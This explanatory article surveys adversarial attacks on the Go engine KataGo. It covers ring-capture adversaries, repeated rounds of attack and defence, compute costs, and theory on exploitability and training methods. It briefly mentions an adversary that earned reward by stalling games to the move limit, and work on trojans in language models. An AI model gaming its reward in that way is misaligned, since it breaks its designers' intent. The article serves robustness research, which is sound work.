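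Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the ring attack made for the December 2023 network before he won with it in May 2024, at 512 visits. In the failed games, KataGo defended the ring just in time. He got past this by disguising his last threat with a move that filled one of the ring's liberties while also threatening to cut off and capture a tail of stones attached to the ring. KataGo let him capture the tail. It was still well ahead and had one more chance to save the ring, but it played elsewhere.

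The larger ring was much easier to win with. In July 2024, he used it to win at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts. He aimed for a ring with an eye of its own and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. KataGo made one odd defensive move that seemed to be a partial response to the threat, but later passed up a move that would have produced a local standoff and given it time to escape.

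Each of these is a single win, so they don't establish a success rate, and Pelrine is an expert and a member of the research team. He also used the December 2023 network each time to make the attacks comparable, so these games don't show how a person would do against the May 2024 network. Still, a strong amateur could beat KataGo after a year of training on ring positions, even when it used enough search to play at a superhuman level.

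### Did KataGo learn the general idea?

Wu's hope in early 2023 that enough ring positions would push KataGo towards a better general method proved too optimistic. The results were closer to the opposing view in the LessWrong discussion, that each case would need its own repair. Wu later pointed out that ring positions can differ in many ways. The ring can be large or small, and have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race with the group inside it, with a group outside it or with both, and any of them may be involved in a ko. Each combination is a slightly different problem, and an adversary doesn't need to explore them all, so it settles on the first one or two that work. Which attack it finds is therefore partly an accident, and fixing that attack leaves many others untouched.

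Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied and are difficult even for professionals, but they happen constantly in self-play, so KataGo gets to practise them. Wu complains that too little of what it learns from them carries over to cyclic groups.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that a human amateur can defend against all the ring attacks in the same way, by capturing the group inside before the ring runs out of liberties. A person who understood one of the attacks would therefore almost certainly know how to deal with the next.

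KataGo learned something more general than a list of positions. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says it now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. The narrower range of shapes in the December 2023 attack also suggests some variations had stopped working. This may be enough for someone who uses KataGo to study normal games, but it's much less useful against an adversary that can play thousands of games in search of the remaining cases. Wu says that "from a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved."

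Training on a larger share of cyclic-group positions might have worked better, since they never made up more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. The research team tested this in a separate experiment, using a much larger share of these positions and nine rounds of attack and defence.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo that any of these attacks targeted. KataGo's developers released the first of a series of larger, stronger networks that month, but the researchers didn't attack it because they would have had to adapt their software first.

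KataGo's training site lists two major additions since then, both from outside contributors. In March 2026 a developer known as hzy, sponsored by the company ZhiziGo, released a network trained mostly on KataGo's public data. An even larger network followed in April, and the project began using it to generate self-play games. If the public data includes the games that started from ring positions, the March network presumably learned from them too.

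KataGo then adopted a different basic design, the transformer. Version 1.16.5, released in May 2026 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*), added experimental training for transformers, though the playing engine couldn't yet run them. By early August the project had released finished transformer networks. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses players' games, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that its analysis is much stronger at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". In 2024, by contrast, the research team's transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation.

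None of these announcements mentions ring-shaped groups. AI Sensei gives no figures for its claim about complicated fights, and most such fights don't involve ring-shaped groups. Wu's remarks in the Go Magic interview don't settle the matter either, because they were published in March 2026, before the transformer networks. The conversation may date from 2024 or 2025, since the interviewer places the original research "a year or two ago".

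The new design doesn't guarantee protection against ring attacks, because the earlier transformer lost 78% of its games to one at 65,536 visits. But that network was small by KataGo's standards, and its training included no prepared ring positions. The 2026 networks are stronger and may have learned from years of such positions, so we can't use the old result to estimate how often they would lose. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026 doesn't help with that estimate either, since there is no sign that it involved ring-shaped groups.

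Nobody appears to have published an attack on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, transformer or otherwise. These networks probably handle the known ring positions well, as Wu describes. A newly trained adversary would probably still find others that they misplay, since that has happened with every repaired network researchers have attacked so far.

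## Did repeated rounds of attack and defence produce a robust engine?

Nine rounds of attack and defence produced a version of KataGo that, at 256 visits per move, won more than 95% of its games against the last adversary it trained on. But at 65,536 visits, it lost 42% of its games to a new adversary that had trained against the finished version. Two other new adversaries beat it easily at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096.

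### What counts as robust

No engine plays Go perfectly, so some possible opponent can always beat it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* therefore uses three narrower definitions of robustness.

An engine has human robustness if it never loses a game that a person of ordinary skill could have saved by taking over for a few moves. In this thought experiment, an all-knowing observer picks when the person steps in but gives no hint about what to play, because people choosing the moments themselves would need to foresee the engine's mistakes or play better than it overall. The person must also find the better move reliably and for a good reason. A beginner who saves a ring by needlessly capturing stones that were already dead doesn't count, because that habit disappears as the beginner improves.

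Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack:

R(π, p) = min c(σ), over every σ that wins at least a share 1 − p of its games against π.

Here π is the engine, σ is an adversary that uses no more compute per move than π, and c(σ) is the compute used to train σ. A copy of π wins half its games against π, so for p = 0.5 the minimum is at most the compute used to train π. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on R, but a failed attack doesn't establish a lower limit, because someone else might find a method that needs less compute.

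Inference-compute robustness measures how well an engine corrects its mistakes when it has more time to search. The researchers give the engine more visits and compare how quickly its win rate rises against the adversary with how quickly it rises against a copy of the engine whose visits stay fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the engine isn't robust in this sense.

### The nine rounds

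The experiment started with v0, the June 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and a0, their cyclic adversary. In each round, the team trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. This produced victims v1 to v9 and adversaries a1 to a9.

The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves in the adversary games, so those games supplied about 10% of the training data. In trial runs, playing 20% or more of the games against the adversary often made the victim much weaker at normal Go, while playing 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

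Each defence run ended when the victim's win rate stopped rising. An attack run ended when the adversary was winning most of its games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its budget. The team didn't apply this rule consistently, and training for the later adversaries ended at much lower visit counts.

| Round | Training the victim (V100-days) | Training the adversary (V100-days) | Most visits the adversary trained against |
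|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The share of adversarial games was far larger than in KataGo's own repair, and nobody had to choose positions, since the adversary created them during play. Playing whole games collects useful positions more slowly, but it requires no knowledge of Go and works for attacks that nobody has analysed yet.

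The larger share made the weakness to the known attack much quicker to fix. In the first round, the victim's results against the original adversary levelled off after about 16 million training steps, whereas KataGo's main network had needed several hundred million. The team trained the victim for another 45 million steps in the hope of a 100% win rate, but it never reached one. Later victims rarely reached 100% either, although their opponents followed a weak and repetitive plan.

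The defence made the engine slightly weaker at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, v9's estimated rating is 5,017 Elo, 107 points below the original network's but still far above any human's.

### Did the two sides go round in circles?

The rounds of attack and defence did not go in circles, as they can when each new defence undoes an old one. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, and each adversary could beat the victims from earlier rounds. The victims' training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped. The adversaries lost their old data during each round, so their new attacks must have worked on the older victims without further training against them.

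All nine adversaries captured rings, but they set up the captures differently. The first built a small living group inside a ring that had an eye of its own. The second built a very large inside group. Adversaries a4 to a6 claimed an area first and let the victim invade it. The invasion cut off a small group, which the victim then surrounded. The next two used inside groups with ko fights.

The ninth adversary also tried ko fights, then switched to a diamond of four stones. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of annotated games on the team's website, shows one of this adversary's wins against v9 at 65,536 visits. The diamond is complete on move 39, and v9's ring around it is complete by move 80. The adversary lets the ring grow and slowly encloses it. By move 193 v9 can no longer save the ring, and it loses the stones on move 231.

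This adversary won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. The study's introduction gives the adversary's win rate as 90% without stating the number of visits, which must have been lower.

Adversaries a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against v5, v6 and v8, the victims they were trained to beat. The researchers doubt that these victims were more robust than v9, because a9 beats all of the earlier victims at 4,096 visits. They think the weaker adversaries' training probably got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little. Two of the three also had short training runs.

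The later rounds tested the method less than a reader might expect from the total of nine. When v9 trained against a8, it was already winning about 97% of those games at the 300 visits used in training. This rate hardly changed during the run, so v9 had little left to learn from that opponent. The researchers question whether training against such weak adversaries was useful.

### Two attacks from outside the sequence

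The ninth adversary had an unusual advantage because it was built on eight earlier adversaries trained against v1 to v8. A real attacker might only have access to the finished engine, so the team trained two more adversaries against v9 without using those earlier versions.

One of them started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that hadn't yet learned to capture rings, as the adversary that found the gift attack did, but it still learned a ring attack. The team calls it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It also gets v9 to build its ring with bamboo joints, which are normally very secure connections.

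This simplified position shows one joint in the lower left corner of a larger board, without the rest of the ring. X is the adversary and O is v9. O's stones on the right are safe, and so are all of X's except the one at E4.

```
    A B C D E F
5   X X X X O O
4   . O O O X .
3   X . . X O O
2   X O O X . .
1   X X X X . .
```

The joint consists of the O stones at B4, C4, B2 and C2. If X plays in the gap at B3, O can connect at C3, but the whole group then has only one liberty, at A4, and X captures it by playing there. O should instead capture the stone at E4 by playing F4, which joins the upper three stones to the safe ones and loses at most two stones.

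In the annotated game, v9 builds its first bamboo joint on move 24, and the ring takes shape by move 102. The adversary spends more than a hundred moves surrounding it. From move 217 it threatens to split the joints, and v9 answers each threat by connecting, which uses up its own liberties. An amateur would have taken one of the loose stones instead. After the last connection, on move 222, the adversary captures everything.

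The atari adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The stall adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed just 211 more V100-days of training. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It begins by passing several times, and in the annotated game it doesn't place a stone until move 9. The researchers don't know why the passes help. When the adversary is Black, v9 could pass too and win at once on komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Switching the setting off defeats the attack in those games, though the researchers suspect that training with it off would have produced a different ring attack.

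Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than v9 used in the matches they won, but they weren't winning by looking further ahead. Playing without search, the atari adversary won 13% of its games against v9 at 512 visits. The stall adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

### What did the attacks cost?

According to the study, a9 took 26% as much compute as v9, and the atari adversary took 5%. These percentages depend on what the 28,296 V100-days attributed to v9 include.

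| Part of v9's total | V100-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training up to June 2022 | 21,681 |
| The original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Adversaries a1 to a8 | 4,109 |
| All nine defence runs | 282 |

Most of the total went into teaching the engine to play Go, most of the rest into finding attacks, and only 1% into defending against them.

The 7,337 V100-days for a9 include the original adversary and all nine attack runs. The 26% figure therefore counts the first eight rounds of attack in both a9's total and v9's. If v9's total included only the training of the engine itself, a9's total would be 33% of it. The last step from a8 to a9 took 1,005 V100-days, less than 4% of v9's total, but only someone who already had a8 could attack with so little compute.

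The atari adversary's 5% of v9's compute is a better guide to how much compute an outsider would need. Its 1,401 V100-days include training the early adversary it started from. An appendix gives 6% instead of 5%, which fits if v9's total there excludes the compute used to train the adversaries.

The attack runs together took 18 times as much compute as the defence runs, or about 15 times as much without a9, which no victim trained against. Part of the gap came from inefficiency. In round 4, for example, the adversary trained for 420 V100-days against an unfinished version of the victim, which the researchers think they could have skipped.

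Most of the difference has a more basic cause, though, which is that the adversary has to discover a plan, while the victim only has to learn a reply to it. Nearly every game the adversary plays is uninformative until it finds a plan, and its games get slower because it has to practise against a victim that searches more and more. The victim faces the finished plan in every game against the adversary.

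Attacks take little compute compared with training the whole engine but a lot compared with training the defence, because the defence is a small addition to an engine that already plays well. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses in advance has to supply the compute for both attack and defence and find all the important weaknesses, while an attacker needs to find only one.

### How much protection did v9 gain?

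v9 is clearly not robust under the definition based on human mistakes. A person could beat all of the ring attacks by capturing the inside group in time, and could beat the atari adversary by not filling their own liberties. The results of the nine rounds suggest that v9 learned responses to particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule of capturing the inside group in time.

A test against KataGo's own repaired networks supports this. The ninth adversary had never played the December 2023 network, but beat it in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Two separate repairs, using different methods, had failed to cover the same kind of ring.

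But some of v9's training did carry over to new attacks. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 5% of its games against v9, apparently also at 256 visits, even though v9 had never trained against it. The victims' results against this adversary improved up to v4 and then levelled off, roughly when the adversaries in the experiment stopped training against high visit counts. Stronger opponents in the later rounds might therefore have produced further improvement.

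The defence also made new attacks harder to train at high visit counts. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that finding new attacks took more training than against an undefended KataGo, but this was not true at low visit counts. After 500 V100-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had managed against the undefended network. The atari adversary kept improving for most of its training, but stalled before it could win regularly at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won almost every game.

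A flat learning curve is weak evidence that v9 is safe from outsiders at high visits, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred V100-days before it suddenly improved. The researchers don't know why some attacks continue to work against deeper search. They considered whether it helps to start from an adversary that already wins at high visits. The stall adversary and the one that beat KataGo's May 2024 network both started that way, but only the second still works at high visits.

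An outsider could also train an adversary the way a9 was trained. KataGo is public, so anyone with enough compute could run their own rounds of attack and defence and then try the resulting adversary on someone else's engine. The results against the December 2023 network show that this can work. Iterated training therefore seems to have made a reliable attack at high visits harder, but not hard enough to stop a determined attacker.

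### Could cheaper attacks or continual updates help?

The researchers' hope that training against enough attacks could protect an engine depends on a much cheaper way to produce those attacks.

One candidate is latent adversarial training. It disturbs the network's internal activations during training and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway, rather than searching for real positions that fool it. In Go, this might avoid the need to train a new adversary for every weakness. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested this approach on images and text. The method often improved robustness to new attacks and helped remove trojans (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger), but in some configurations it made trojans harder to remove.

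An attack that takes little compute is also only useful for training if it's strong enough. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained language models to recognise spam while an attacker added misleading text to the messages. When the training used a strong attack, which optimised the added text, the attacker's success rate fell to 10% or less in all 16 runs, but none of the models trained against random text reached that target. Training against the weak adversaries in the later rounds of the Go experiment may have had a similar problem.

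The defender may not catch up even if both sides use more compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared attack and defence across language models of very different sizes. When both sides doubled their compute, the attacker's success rate went up. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models got larger, so it might eventually reverse. The rates don't transfer to Go, because these attackers tailored their text to each message instead of training one adversary to win whole games.

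The researchers also suggest training methods that use a population of varied opponents. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such methods made players harder to exploit, though a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every one of them.

Another option is to let the engine keep learning while people use it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes a precedent in poker. During a 120,000-hand match against professionals, the program Libratus used the time between sessions to work out new responses to the bet sizes they had used most.

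If a Go engine learned from its losses, defending it would take less compute than attacking it. A frozen engine keeps losing to the same attack, so the attacker only has to find it once. Against an engine that learned, the attacker would have to keep finding new attacks. In the nine-round experiment, each attack took hundreds of V100-days, while each repair took between 8 and 85. With a hundred V100 graphics cards working efficiently in parallel, the shortest repair would take about two hours.

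The engine would still have to lose games before it could learn from them, which is acceptable in Go but not where a single failure does serious harm. Its developers would also have to check each update for new faults. An attacker could win or lose on purpose to influence what the engine learns.

Nobody appears to have published a test of latent adversarial training or continual updates against ring attacks in Go.

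## Does an unambiguous reward guarantee sound play in unfamiliar positions?

An unambiguous reward does not guarantee sound play in unfamiliar positions. KataGo learned from games with correctly recorded winners, yet it lost almost every game against an opponent that novices can beat.

Expecting a clear reward to produce sound play assumes three things: that the reward ranks outcomes correctly, that nobody can exploit a player who plays perfectly by that reward, and that training on the reward produces such a player. In Go, the first two are true, but training did not produce such a player.

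### What the ring attack refutes

The attacks give no reason to doubt the reward. When the adversary captured a ring of stones and won, KataGo really had lost, and the scoring program recorded a loss. The adversary learned its attack from the same kind of score.

Perfect play in Go is provably unexploitable. The superko rule prevents endless repetition, so every game ends, and positions can be classified by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and it is lost if no move does. (Komi usually includes half a point, which rules out draws, and a "position" here includes the earlier boards that superko forbids.) Repeating this step settles every position, back to the empty board. A player in a won position who always moves to a position that is lost for the opponent will win, however strange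 the opponent's strategy.

Game theorists call this procedure backward induction. It would take far too long in Go, so KataGo has to learn from a tiny sample of possible games. Nobody expected that to produce perfect play, but it also didn't bring KataGo close enough to make its remaining flaws hard to exploit. The adversary needed only about 14% of KataGo's training compute to exploit them. Other engines share the weakness, but they also learned by self-play, so their failures don't show that every way of training on wins must fail.

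### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high reward for something its designers didn't want, because the reward measures the wrong thing. The gift adversary came close to this when it learned to stall until its games hit the move limit.

KataGo already earns a low reward when it loses a ring, because it then loses the game, so changing the reward wouldn't help. There is also no sign that KataGo is pursuing some other aim. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, so it is wrong about who is ahead.

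A developer can look for reward hacking by examining the highest-reward games and checking whether the play is what the designers wanted. KataGo's wins would pass this check, so the developer would miss its weakness against cyclic-group attacks, which appears in losses of a kind that self-play rarely produces.

### Average error and the worst opponent

Training reduces an average. Let e(s) be the chance of winning that an engine throws away in a situation s, compared with perfect play, and let d(s) be the share of self-play games in which s arises. The engine's average error in self-play is

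A = Σ d(s) × e(s).

A new opponent σ changes how often each situation arises, from d(s) to d_σ(s), but doesn't change e(s). The average error against this opponent satisfies

Σ d_σ(s) × e(s) ≤ C × A, where C is the largest value of d_σ(s) / d(s).

C is the largest factor by which an opponent can increase the frequency of any situation relative to self-play. A low average error in self-play protects the engine against opponents with a small C. If an opponent can reach a situation that never arises in self-play, C is infinite and the average guarantees nothing. Exploitability is a maximum over all opponents, so it takes into account the one who steers the game most effectively towards the engine's mistakes.

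Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw decides 1 self-play game in 100,000. A version of the engine without the flaw would win at most 50.001% of its games against the old one, a gain of 0.007 Elo. Detecting that gain would take about ten billion games, while KataGo tested new networks over 200.

The flaw would barely affect the training loss either. KataGo's training gives value errors a weight of 1.5. If the value head gave the loser a 99% chance of winning at every recorded position in that one game, each position would add 1.5 × ln 100, or about 6.9, to the loss, but the average over 100,000 games would rise by only 0.00007. Raising the network's confidence in all its other forecasts from 99% to 99.005% would lower the average by slightly more than that, if those forecasts were right.

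Suppose an opponent can force the situation in 98% of games, wins all of those and loses the rest. Then C is 98,000, and the engine's exploitability is at least 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, where the maximum is 1. The engine plays exactly as it did in self-play, but this opponent leads it by about 676 Elo points.

Rings are probably more common than the flaw in this example, but not by enough to change the argument. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. He says a notable case comes up in professional Go only every few years and usually makes the news. He also takes KataGo's early progress on prepared ring positions as evidence that such rings had rarely come up before.

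Even so, 0.1% of more than 50 million self-play games would be at least 50,000 games. KataGo's training games may have included thousands of large rings. Many would have contributed little to its training, because a ring affects the result only if one side can capture it and finds the moves to do it.

When neither side finds the capture, the game confirms the mistake, because the value head learns to predict

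V_π(s) = the chance of winning from s when the engine π plays both sides,

which can differ completely from the result of perfect play. More games of this kind wouldn't help until the search started to find the capture.

Exploitability is a limited measure because a single losing line can push it to the maximum. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one such line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. By that standard, KataGo is much better than a player who always resigns, though finding its weakness still took far less compute than training KataGo.

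### When does self-play converge?

The proofs that idealised self-play leads to unexploitable play apply to procedures that differ from KataGo's in important ways. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure, fictitious play. In each round, the learner finds the best response to the average of all its earlier strategies. As the rounds continue, the exploitability of this average approaches zero.

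Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. A learner that responds only to its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back. Each version beats the one before, but an opponent who knows which version it is facing can always win. If the learner instead responds to its whole history, it gradually approaches an even mixture of the three, which nobody can exploit.

KataGo doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Fictitious play requires the best possible response in every round, and a best response to KataGo would exploit its worst mistakes. KataGo's training searches for somewhat better moves in positions that tend to arise when it plays itself. The guarantee also covers the average of all past strategies after unlimited rounds, whereas people use one of KataGo's latest networks after a limited amount of training.

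The average matters less in Go than in rock-paper-scissors, because Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves. Every position has one correct value, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. Self-play could in principle find these values if it kept visiting every position and stored each value separately. It would learn the values of the last positions from the final score, then the values of the positions before them, and so on.

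Neither condition holds in practice. KataGo can visit only a tiny fraction of Go's possible states, and it uses the same network weights for all of them. A rule that works in nearly every common position therefore also determines how it plays in rare ones. These gaps in coverage and generalisation are a more likely explanation than an endless cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. There is no evidence that KataGo ever learned to judge rings correctly and then forgot.

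### Does strong play become more transitive?

Plain self-play works best if a player that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) prove that the results in any symmetric zero-sum game split into a transitive part, which a rating for each player explains, and a cyclic part, which no set of ratings can explain. Cycles can break this condition, and a player trained by self-play can then improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

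They also warn that a player who seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle nobody has seen yet. This fits KataGo's history, in which matches between successive networks, other engines and human players gave a fairly consistent ranking until someone trained the adversary.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles among strategies should matter less as players improve, which is a reason to worry less about strong players. They compare games to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents how many strategies form cycles at each skill level. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards perfect play.

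"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player begins by placing stones on their own half of the board, in an order that identifies their strategy. The 180 points on each half allow about 2^1000 different orders. Both players then look up which strategy is supposed to win and play accordingly, resigning if necessary. This method can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including the cycle. But these strategies play Go very badly, so the proof doesn't show whether strong strategies also form such cycles.

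The evidence for the narrow upper part is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 players for each game from standard search programs, varying their depth and random seeds, and found the predicted shape. Their Go board was only 3 by 3. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS. Neither test included opponents trained to beat one particular strong player, so neither was likely to reveal a weakness like KataGo's.

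Wang and colleagues present the ring attack as evidence against the idea that strong play is mostly transitive. The attack contradicts the simplest spinning-top model, in which every player at one level beats everyone at the levels below. But Czarnecki and colleagues also use a looser model, in which a group of strategies is stronger than the group below it even if some members lose. The ring attack, in which one weak player beats one strong player, is compatible with this looser model.

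Supporters of the spinning top could also reply that KataGo isn't close enough to perfect play. This may be true, but it makes the theory less reassuring. KataGo is rated more than 1,200 points above any human in history at 4,096 visits, so a very high rating evidently does not prove that a player is above the skill levels where cycles occur. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people, because an algorithm can find a very weak strategy that happens to beat the opponent it was given.

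### Why one rating isn't enough

The Elo system turns a win rate p into a rating difference:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits is 97.3%, which under the Elo formula corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027), or about 623 points. KataGo's estimated rating with that much search is 5,124, so the adversary's would be about 5,747. That would be almost 1,900 points above the best human ever, but the adversary ranked around 17 kyu on KGS and lost to a novice.

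No other choice of ratings solves the problem. Call the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and an amateur who beats the adversary a, k and m. Whatever their values,

(a − k) + (k − m) + (m − a) = 0.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. For player ratings to predict these results, all three rating differences would have to be positive, which is impossible because they add up to zero.

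Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition shows how much a rating leaves out. In the following illustration, the adversary's lead over KataGo comes from real games. The other two leads are invented and correspond to win rates of about 99% and 91%. Each player's rating is its average lead over all three players, including a lead of zero over itself.

| Match-up | Lead in Elo points | Part explained by ratings | Cyclic part |
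|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo | 623 | 15 | 608 |
| KataGo over amateur | 800 | 192 | 608 |
| Amateur over adversary | 400 | −208 | 608 |

On these numbers, KataGo and the adversary have almost equal ratings, and nearly all of the adversary's advantage over KataGo is cyclic. The ratings predict the wrong winner between the amateur and the adversary.

An Elo rating, like the training loss, depends on which games are in the sample. KataGo's rating was estimated from games against opponents who weren't trying to build rings, so it is little help in predicting how KataGo will do against one who is. Elo still predicts games between ordinary opponents well.

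### Are other training methods less exploitable?

Wang and colleagues and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggest several alternatives to plain self-play. Supporters of these alternatives usually cite wins against people or other programs, but such wins can't establish how exploitable a player is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle players that exploit those opponents' flaws.

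Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc poker, a game small enough to calculate the worst case exactly. A player trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lost 0.72 chips per game to a nearly optimal opponent, which looks like a moderate weakness. Against the best possible opponents, its losses in the two seats added up to 4.78 chips, compared with 4.74 for a player that acted at random.

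**Policy-space response oracles (PSRO)** is a training method that keeps every player it produces. In each round, it tabulates how the players do against one another, calculates the best mixture of them, and trains a new player to beat that mixture. This should suit problems like the ring error, because each new player has a direct incentive to find situations that the others misjudge.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three versions of PSRO in two games full of cycles. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas. All three versions of PSRO did much better than self-play when self-play could enter only its final player. When self-play could also enter all its earlier players, it slightly outperformed two of the three versions in Blotto. Part of PSRO's advantage therefore came from keeping old players.

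A larger comparison by Rudolph and colleagues was less favourable to PSRO. They calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO mostly did far worse than carefully tuned self-play, though it sometimes found unexploitable strategies in one game.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original version of PSRO, and exploitability was probably still falling when training stopped. They had also predicted that self-play would do well, so they published all their settings and results for others to check.

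PSRO would also need a lot of compute in Go, because each round trains a new player against the current mixture. If each round took as much compute as training the original cyclic adversary, about seven rounds would use as much as KataGo's entire training.

**Regularised self-play.** The self-play methods that did best in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison all discourage abrupt changes of strategy. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next strategy π to maximise

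E[q(a)] − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL measures how far apart two strategies are. The α term keeps π close to a fixed reference strategy ρ, such as choosing at random, which stops π from becoming too predictable. The last term keeps π close to the current strategy π_t. Together, the two terms reduce the tendency of self-play to cycle through the same strategies.

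DeepNash uses an earlier form of regularisation. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which of their opponent's pieces is which. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won the great majority of its games against eight other programs without training against any of them. It lost a few, but even a perfect Stratego player would lose some games to a lucky gamble. These results don't show how DeepNash would do against an opponent trained to beat it. In Rudolph and colleagues' tests, DeepNash's learning algorithm usually did worse than the simpler methods.

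*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a more demanding test of Ataraxos, a newer Stratego program. The researchers gave the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses. They told him that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play, and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

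This is better evidence than a normal match, because Niemeijer had time and a reason to search for an exploit. But KataGo might have passed the same test, since enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without finding the ring attack. Pelrine learned the attack by studying a machine's games. Ataraxos cost only a few thousand dollars to train, so training an adversary against it would be an affordable next test.

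Plain self-play still produces very strong players. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used only wins and losses to train an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io. It ranked first in all ten weekly public standings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. These results show that the agent is strong, but not that it would hold up against an opponent trained to exploit it, since KataGo also had an impressive record before anyone trained an opponent against it.

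Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) tracks regret, which is how much better a player would have done by choosing a different action. It adjusts each decision to reduce regret, and in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches unexploitable play. This guarantee is useful in poker, where players have to keep their opponents guessing. It's harder to obtain in large games, because the program has to simplify the game or estimate regrets with a neural network.

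Simplifying poker can leave a program open to large losses. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested leading programs, including two of the top three in that year's main competition. Against a specially prepared opponent, all of them would have lost less by folding every hand. Programs that treated similar hands as identical lost more than three big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). These programs had done well against each other, much as KataGo had against normal opponents.

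**Leagues and populations.** AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included "exploiters", players trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this design. If a population covers all the strategies that matter at one level of skill, a new player that beats every member must belong to a higher level. In their experiments, small populations cycled among strategies, while sufficiently large ones nearly always reached the best available strategy.

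The players in those experiments came from a ready-made pool of about a thousand, so covering a level was feasible. In full-size Go, nobody knows how many kinds of ring attack a population would have to include. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) proposes a simpler version, in which an agent trains against a varied population without a special role for exploiters. In the Street Fighter experiment, such methods helped but didn't stop newly trained opponents.

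Another option is to search for difficult situations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that does this for TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID makes small changes to the positions of the players and the ball, and keeps the situations in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference player. The search found serious mistakes, including some involving the offside rule. In Go, such a search would need a reference player that handles rings properly. If the reference were another version of KataGo with the same blind spot, the comparison would not reveal the weakness.

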